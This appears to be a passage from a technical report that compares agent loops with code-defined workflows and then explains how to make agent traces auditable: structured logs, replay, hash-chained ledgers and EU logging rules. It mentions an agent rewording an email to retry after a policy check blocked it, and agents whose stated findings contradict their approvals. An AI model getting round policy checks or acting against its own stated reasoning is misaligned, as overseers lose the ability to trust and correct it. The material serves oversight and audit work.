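The averages hide large differences between models. Best-of-N raised GLM 4.7 Flash's programming score by 18 points, while debating lowered its mathematics score by 9.5 points. With debating, Gemma 4 scored 92.5% in mathematics, only two points above the 90.5% it scored with a plain call. Most of its apparent 11-point gain comes from the choice of baseline, a single call that scored 81.5% with a prompt Leins and colleagues wrote by hand because automatic tuning had brought no improvement in mathematics. A workflow that helps one model can therefore harm another, and a developer who changes models should test the workflow again.

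### Bugs that no fixed pipeline can locate in advance

The best evidence for model control comes from software repair, where nobody knows beforehand which file contains the bug. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested six coding systems with three open-weight models on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs with tests that check the repair.

Four of the systems are agent loops. AutoCodeRover fixes the order of the phases in code, but the model directs the search within them. Agentless, the fixed pipeline from Rombaut's sample, locates the bug in set stages and then writes a patch.

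| System | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (loop) | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode (loop) | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| mini-SWE-agent (loop) | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent (loop) | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| AutoCodeRover (fixed phases) | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| Agentless (fixed pipeline) | 39 | 23 | 17 |

With every model, the best loop solved at least 23 more tasks than either of the more structured systems. One would expect this if the right next step depends on what the last one uncovered. In a loop, the model can run the program, read the error, open another file and look for the bug elsewhere, while a pipeline that picks the wrong file at the first stage can't go back and correct the choice.

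The model in Agentless couldn't run commands, though. Zhao and colleagues also limited Agentless to one patch per task and switched off the tests it normally uses to check its patches. Their result shows that a full agent loop beats a cut-down pipeline, and some of the difference must come from the agent's ability to run code.

The budgets differed even more. The best loops used roughly 20 to 150 times as many tokens per solved task as Agentless. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands made a median of 119 model calls per task and Agentless made four. For the same money, a pipeline could write dozens of patches and test them all. It might still do worse than the loops, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

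Giving the model control doesn't guarantee a good result either. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in one loop, 39 in the fixed pipeline and only 22 in another loop, SWE-agent. Of its 78 failures in SWE-agent, 95% were runs that stopped making progress or used up their budget. Including failed runs, it used 88 million tokens there per solved task. For this model, the design of the loop mattered more than the choice between the best loop and the pipeline.

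Stronger models may use fewer tokens when they control the run. Zhao and colleagues estimate from public records that GPT-5 in OpenHands solved 70 of the same tasks at about one million tokens each, against 15.6 million for Qwen3-Coder-Next. GPT-5 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so current model-controlled loops may do considerably better. Each combination had only one run per task, which makes small differences in the table unreliable but casts little doubt on the large ones.

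*Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) also found that coding agents consistently beat a workflow that sent the model prepared prompts, this time at repairing research code that no longer reproduces its results. Both methods used Qwen3-Coder. The agents could also interact more with the files and the errors, so this comparison, like the one on software bugs, cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of access to feedback.

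### Deciding when to search

Looking up information before answering a question involves fewer decisions, so it is easier to see where a model's choices help. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's context. In the first, a fixed pipeline, a classifier decides whether a question needs a search, a model rewrites every query, and another program reorders the results. In the second, the model decides whether to search, how to word the query and whether to search again.

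| Decision | Measure | Fixed pipeline | Model in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to search, for finance questions | F1 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Whether to search, for questions about English grammar | F1 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Whether to search, for factual claims to verify | F1 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| How to word the query | Ranking quality | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| How to improve the results | Ranking quality | 49.5 | 43.9 |

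The model was better than the pipeline at wording queries, especially for general questions, where it scored 51.7 against the pipeline's 43.9. The pipeline rewrote every query in the same way, but the model could leave a good query alone or change it to suit the question. The model was also slightly better at recognising which finance and grammar questions needed a search.

Ferrazzi and colleagues blame the poor results on factual claims on unnecessary searches, but their own figures suggest the opposite problem. The model's recall was 49.3%, so it skipped the search for about half of the claims that needed one. A fixed pipeline can prevent such omissions by always searching, though some of those searches will be unnecessary.

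The model was free to search again but did so in only about 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents it then found were the same as before. The fixed pipeline's win in the last row may be due to its specialised program for reordering results, which the agent lacked. Letting the model decide also cost up to 3.6 times as much.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of such systems, argues that a good control decision should use fewer resources than the step it might skip and be right more often than a fixed rule, and that nobody has achieved both yet. It gives the example of Adaptive-RAG, an earlier system whose trained router sends 9% of questions to a method taking 0.35 seconds, 53% to one taking 3.08 seconds and 38% to one taking 27.18 seconds. The average is about 12 seconds, less than half the time of always using the most thorough method, but questions that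 the router misjudges get too much or too little work.

Model control should help most in fully exploratory work, such as research where nobody can say what the finished result will look like. None of these studies includes such work, since even the software bugs come with a clear test of success.

### Starting with the model and switching later

A developer can let the model control some tasks and code control others. Larson, in *Building an internal agent*, describes how Imprint came to offer both options. Imprint's programmers post links to proposed code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Larson set up an agent to read the last ten messages, look up each change and mark the ones already merged into the main code.

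The agent mostly worked, but it sometimes marked changes that had not been merged. Colleagues then ignored those changes, which made the marks worse than useless. The rule "if merged, add the mark" is a branch that ordinary code executes without error.

Imprint then added a setting that lets a Python script replace the model as coordinator. The script has the same tools and can still call a model when a step needs judgement. Every new workflow starts with the model in control, and Imprint's developers rewrite it as a script only if it is unreliable or slow. Larson reports that Claude Code can almost always do the rewriting in one attempt, so switching takes little effort.

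This is one company's experience, reported without error counts from before or after the change. It suggests letting the model run the task first, which helps the developer learn the procedure, and moving control to code once the procedure is known and mistakes have become serious. This order works better when a mistake means a wrong mark in a chat channel than when it means a wrong payment, because even the first wrong payment may be too expensive.

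### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What stayed the same | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lwin and Kumar, translating COBOL | Models, tools, prompts, programs | Code slightly better on accuracy and worst runs, with up to 3.5 times fewer tokens; model better on full success | Unequal spending; no number of runs or error margins |
| *Blueprint First, Model Second*, travel planning | Model | Code 35.56%, ATLAS 18.00% (probably 23.33% on the same tasks) | Experts wrote the rules into the code; some figures contradict each other |
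| Qi and colleagues, operating a computer | Model | Code 8 to 20 points better in three categories | Scores from a leaderboard; no definition of a step |
| Wang and colleagues, telecoms design | Model; computing in one comparison | Completion rises from 50% to 75% with the control structure alone | Checks, records and control change together; doubtful ablation data |
| Leins and colleagues, reasoning tasks | Models, tasks, limit on prompt tuning | At most 4.6 points better on average, for two to four times the tokens | Doesn't test who holds control |
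| Zhao and colleagues, repairing software | Models, tasks, grading | Best loops solve 51 to 63 of 100 tasks, fixed pipeline 17 to 39 | Pipeline couldn't run code and used far fewer tokens |
| *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* | Model | Agents consistently better | Agents also had more feedback |
| Ferrazzi and colleagues, document search | Tasks and documents | Model better at wording queries, pipeline better at improving results; mixed on when to search | Different components; model control costs up to 3.6 times as much |
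| Larson, marking merged code | Tools | Script replaced an agent that made false marks | One case, with no error counts |

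## What makes a trace auditable

Moving control into code can make a run easier to check afterwards, even where it barely changes accuracy. An auditor works from the trace, which is the recorded execution path and the inputs and outputs of each step. A trace is auditable if it is complete enough to check against a stated specification of what should have happened.

### Five tests

| Test | What an auditor of the eight-page task needs |
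|---|---|
| The record covers every step | Failed fetches and rejected summaries as well as successful ones |
| Each entry points to its cause | The model reply, rule or person that led to each fetch |
| Nobody can alter the record unnoticed | A way to tell whether someone added page 5 to the log after the run |
| Someone can compare the record with a specification | Page numbers and results in a form that code can match against the list of pages |
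| Someone can replay the run from the record | The stored text of every page and every model reply |

These tests overlap with the five conditions that *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out for judging an agent's conduct after the fact. The conditions don't include replay, but they require a record of who or what was responsible for each action. In one of the paper's examples, a log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second version. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get round the check.

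An auditable trace can show what a model received and what it returned, but not why it produced that output. For example, it can show that the model received the text of page 5 and returned a summary with a wrong date, but not what inside the model caused the mistake.

A system can also be auditable without repeating itself exactly. A model may write a different summary on every run, and each run can still leave a complete record. If a program keeps no log, an auditor has nothing to check, even if the program always takes the same path. Running it again may not help, because the web pages it read may have changed since.

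### Finding the missing page

Suppose an agent loop has logged the following run (F for fetch, S for summarise, R for the report):

```
F1 S1 F1 S1 F2 S2 F3 S3 F4 S4 F6 S6 F7 S7 F8 S8 R
```

The run has eight fetches, eight summaries and one report, the same totals as a correct run. Counting page by page against the earlier rules, which require one fetch and one later summary of each page before a single report, reveals the faults:

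| | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 | Page 5 | Page 6 | Page 7 | Page 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fetches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recorded fetches | **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Required summaries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recorded summaries | **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent repeated page 1 and never fetched page 5. A short program could make the same comparison for thousands of runs. Researchers who study business processes call this conformance checking, and Elkoussy and Perez adapted it to agents' tool calls. They write specifications in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, such as "the agent must fetch a page before summarizing it". They illustrate the need for such checks with two runs of one agent that received the same prompt and gave the same correct answer but took different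 steps, a difference that a test of the answer alone would miss.

An agent loop and a developer-defined workflow can produce equally detailed logs, but they differ in where the required numbers in the table come from. In the workflow, the `for` statement and the list of addresses specify before the run that every page gets one summary and that the report comes last. In the agent loop, the nearest equivalent may be a prompt such as "read these eight pages and write a report", which doesn't specify whether fetching page 1 twice is a fault. This is why *Blueprint First, Model Second* describes its expert-written programs as auditable.

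Comparing a workflow's trace with its program shows only that the program ran as written. If the developer left page 5 out of the program, the trace will still match. To catch that mistake, the auditor needs a separate statement of the requirement, such as the user's original list of addresses. The same is true when a model wrote the program for the task.

### Logs, checkpoints and replay

An auditor can do little with a log that consists of free text. A structured event log gives every entry the same named fields. The ninth entry in the run above might look like this:

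```
entry=9  step=fetch  page=4  attempt=1  cause=entry 8  result=ok  text=<stored copy>
```

The cause is entry 8 because the model requested page 4 in the same reply that summarised page 3.

Leaving out one field can make a rule impossible to check. The bounded version of the eight-page workflow allowed three attempts at each fetch, so fetching page 1 twice is acceptable if the first attempt failed. If the log has no `result` field, nobody can tell a permitted retry from a needless repeat. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, which is a third possible verdict besides "complied" and "violated".

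A gap in the log could mean either that a step never happened or that the program failed to record it. One remedy is to write an entry when a step starts and another when it ends. If the program crashes in the middle of a payment, the first entry at least shows that money may have moved.

Complete logs can still be hard to use, so *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) groups the raw events and links each claim in an agent's result to the actions, files and checks that support it. For the eight-page report, a reader could then go from a sentence to the summary behind it, and from there to the page.

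A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state. NormCode, a language for writing AI workflows (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025), saves one to a database at the end of every execution cycle. A user can resume an interrupted run from a checkpoint or start a new branch from it. If the code has changed since the checkpoint, NormCode by default reruns the steps whose definitions changed and keeps the other stored results. One run can then contain results from two versions of the code, so the log has to record which version produced each result.

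Checkpoints save the state a run has reached but not the steps that led to it, so they don't replace a log. After page 4 in the sample run, the saved state might contain four summaries but no sign that the agent had fetched page 1 twice.

Replay runs the program again but feeds it the recorded results instead of calling the model and the tools. Temporal, a platform for long-running programs, recovers from crashes this way. Suppose the eight-page workflow crashes after the fourth summary. Temporal restarts the program from the top and returns the stored result for each step in the history, so the program reaches page 5 with its four summaries intact and makes only the five remaining model calls. If the program requests a different step from the one in the history, Temporal reports an error because the code no longer matches the run.

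Replaying a run from recorded replies follows the same path every time and doesn't send any emails or payments twice. Calling the model again would be a poor substitute, since the second run may take a different path even at temperature zero.

Replay works for agent loops too, because the code around the model is ordinary code. A developer can also use it to test a repair, such as a new check that would have stopped the run when the agent skipped page 5. But if the repair makes the run take a new path, the log has no model replies for that path, and the developer has to call the model again.

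### A ledger that reveals changes

Few agent systems protect their logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record their actions, found that the descriptions it reviewed did not show that anyone could detect tampering with the logs.

Seck addresses this in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* with a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. If $c_i$ is the content of entry $i$, its hash is

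$$h_i = \text{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two texts and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. Suppose someone changes entry 3 of the sample log from "fetch page 1" to "fetch page 5" to hide the omission. The entry no longer matches $h_3$, and correcting $h_3$ breaks the match with $h_4$, and so on to the end.

Someone with full control of the database could still recalculate every hash from entry 3 onwards and leave a consistent chain. They could also delete the last few entries, since a shorter chain is still valid. To detect either change, the auditor needs a copy of the latest hash that the operator can't change, or digital signatures made with a key that the operator doesn't hold. Nian and colleagues rank signed records above hash chains for a similar reason. None of these measures can detect an entry that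 was false when the system wrote it.

These safeguards add little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call. A model call usually takes at least a second.

When the model chooses the order of steps in Seck's system, the ledger records each choice and the model's stated reason before the step runs. Model-authored control flow can therefore leave a tamper-evident record of its control decisions. Judging whether the model should have chosen a step also requires a specification. Seck's code enforces a small specification that sets which steps every run must include, the maximum number of steps and the required last step.

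### Recording what each step received

If an agent loop's summary of page 8 contains a false claim, the mistake could have come from page 8, any earlier page, or something the model wrote along the way. Even if the log contains all of that text, the auditor may have to search for a long time to find the source.

NormCode narrows the search for the source of an error by giving each step only the inputs specified in the plan. A step that summarises page 8 receives only page 8, so a claim from page 3 can't reach it. Each step also has a number that reflects its place in the plan, such as 1.3.2, which an auditor can use to look up what the step received and returned. The language separates steps that call a model from steps that only move data, so the auditor can see where a model could have introduced an error.

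NormCode avoids copying long documents by passing pointers to files between steps and loading a file only when a step needs it. If someone edited a file after the run, an auditor with only the pointer would see the wrong text, so the record also needs a copy of the file or its hash.

Guan and colleagues state that their compiler checks a plan's structure, not whether the plan achieves its purpose. Their evidence is also limited. NormCode ran its own compiler and added numbers of up to 150 digits without error, but the addition ultimately ran as Python code. They haven't yet compared NormCode with other frameworks or tested whether auditors find more faults when they use it. The isolation also means that a model that sees only page 8 can't detect that it contradicts page 3 unless the developer adds a step that compares them.

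### An auditor that cannot edit the run

Co-Sight, ZTE's system for telecoms design, uses one program to do the work and another, the auditor, to grade it. The auditor reads the trace after the run but never changes the trace, the plan or the output. An auditor that could edit any of these could remove the fault it was supposed to report.

Wang and colleagues describe four layers of checks: rules, structure, meaning and consistency across tasks. All except the checks on meaning depend only on the trace, so they return the same result every time. One structural check compares the output files with a contract that specifies their names, minimum number and minimum length. For the eight-page task, the contract might require at least eight summary files of at least three lines each. The check catches the missing page 5 if the agent names files by page, because the second summary of page 1 overwrites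 the first and only seven files remain. If the agent instead numbers files in the order it writes them, there are eight files and the check passes.

The auditor scores a run on six dimensions and then applies a ceiling:

$$S = \min\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j s_j,\; \text{lowest cap among the red lines crossed}\right).$$

Here $s_j$ is the score on dimension $j$, from 0 to 5, and $w_j$ is its weight. A red line is a fault so serious that high scores on other dimensions must not offset it. If skipping a required approval caps the score at 1, a run that would otherwise score 4.8 gets 1.

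Scores on individual dimensions are also capped. A safeguard can earn at most 3 for existing, and can earn 5 only if the run used it. ZTE had good reason for this rule. It found that 7 of the 12 review-rule files in its earlier system were empty, so every output had passed those reviews automatically. A log of that system could have accurately recorded 12 reviews and 12 passes without showing that 7 of the reviews had checked nothing.

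The auditor runs only when other software calls it. If a developer forgets to add that call, runs will end without being audited.

### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Other articles require providers of these systems and organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

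These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment delayed the rules but changed little of substance.

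For most high-risk systems, Article 12 states what the logs are for but not which events they must contain. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, links between a step and its cause, a specification to compare the log with, or enough stored data to replay a run. Standards may add some of these requirements, but by October 2026 the only finished one for high-risk systems concerned quality management. A company could therefore keep the logs that Article 12 requires and still be unable to show that its agent followed the right procedure.

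### What a complete trace leaves open

A trace can prove that a check ran, but not that the model judged well in it. One of Seck's test cases was an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment at two levels of a patient's spine. Only one level met the criteria, so the right answer was partial approval, which the system chose at first. It then found fault with that decision in a step designed to challenge it, recommended a revision in another step, and wrongly changed its answer to full approval, even though every required step had run.

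The system did hold this case for a human reviewer after a second challenge also failed. The paper's results table shows that the system got two of 11 cases wrong, although Seck's headline figure counts only one. It held both for review, but it held seven of the 11 cases in total, and a random seven would have included both errors 38% of the time. A record of human approval has the same limit as a record of a model's check, since it doesn't show whether the person read the case.

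Stated reasons need even more caution. Seck argues that institutions need a record of reasoning as it occurred, not a later summary. Such a record guards against reasons invented afterwards, but a reason that a model writes before deciding may still not drive its decision. In another appeal, a ReAct agent correctly found that the patient did not meet the criteria, then approved the treatment anyway. A second system wrote about 19,000 characters of analysis, reached the same finding and also approved the treatment.

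An auditor can spot the contradiction in those two traces. If the stated reason had agreed with the decision, the trace would have looked consistent whether or not the reason influenced the decision. To test for that influence, someone would have to change the relevant fact, such as whether the patient met the criteria, and see whether the decision changes. That requires new model calls, so replaying the old ones isn't enough.

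### Writing the specification afterwards

An agent loop can also be audited if someone writes a specification for it. A developer can write down the rules for the eight pages and still let the model choose every step. The developer can even write the rules after the run, provided the log has the necessary fields.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 900 stored agent runs, using rules written later. One rule prohibited emails to any address the user had not mentioned. A model wrote a factual account of each run without knowing the rules, and a second call to the same model checked each rule against that account. For eight rules, this took about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the full record for each rule.

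On rules that combined several facts, the method scored 0.777, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This score is roughly the chance that the checker rates a run that broke the rule as more suspicious than one that obeyed it. A larger model given the full records scored 0.713. Neither score is high enough to establish that a particular run broke a rule. The written accounts also missed evidence in long tool results and in the content of messages. The researchers established the correct verdicts for most of the rules with scripts that read the tool results directly, and auditors should also use code to check any rule that is precise enough for it.

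Rules written after a run also can't stop a payment that has already gone out, and their author may know how the run ended and choose rules that excuse it. It is also easier to think of something an agent should not have done than to list every step it should have taken. For example, someone who sees the finished report without the original list of addresses may never realise that there was a page 5.

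Software can derive a specification from past runs instead. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines from agents' logs and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. Such a model describes what agents usually do, which may differ from what they should do. If past runs routinely skipped an approval step, the state machine would encode the omission as normal and might flag the first run that included the step.
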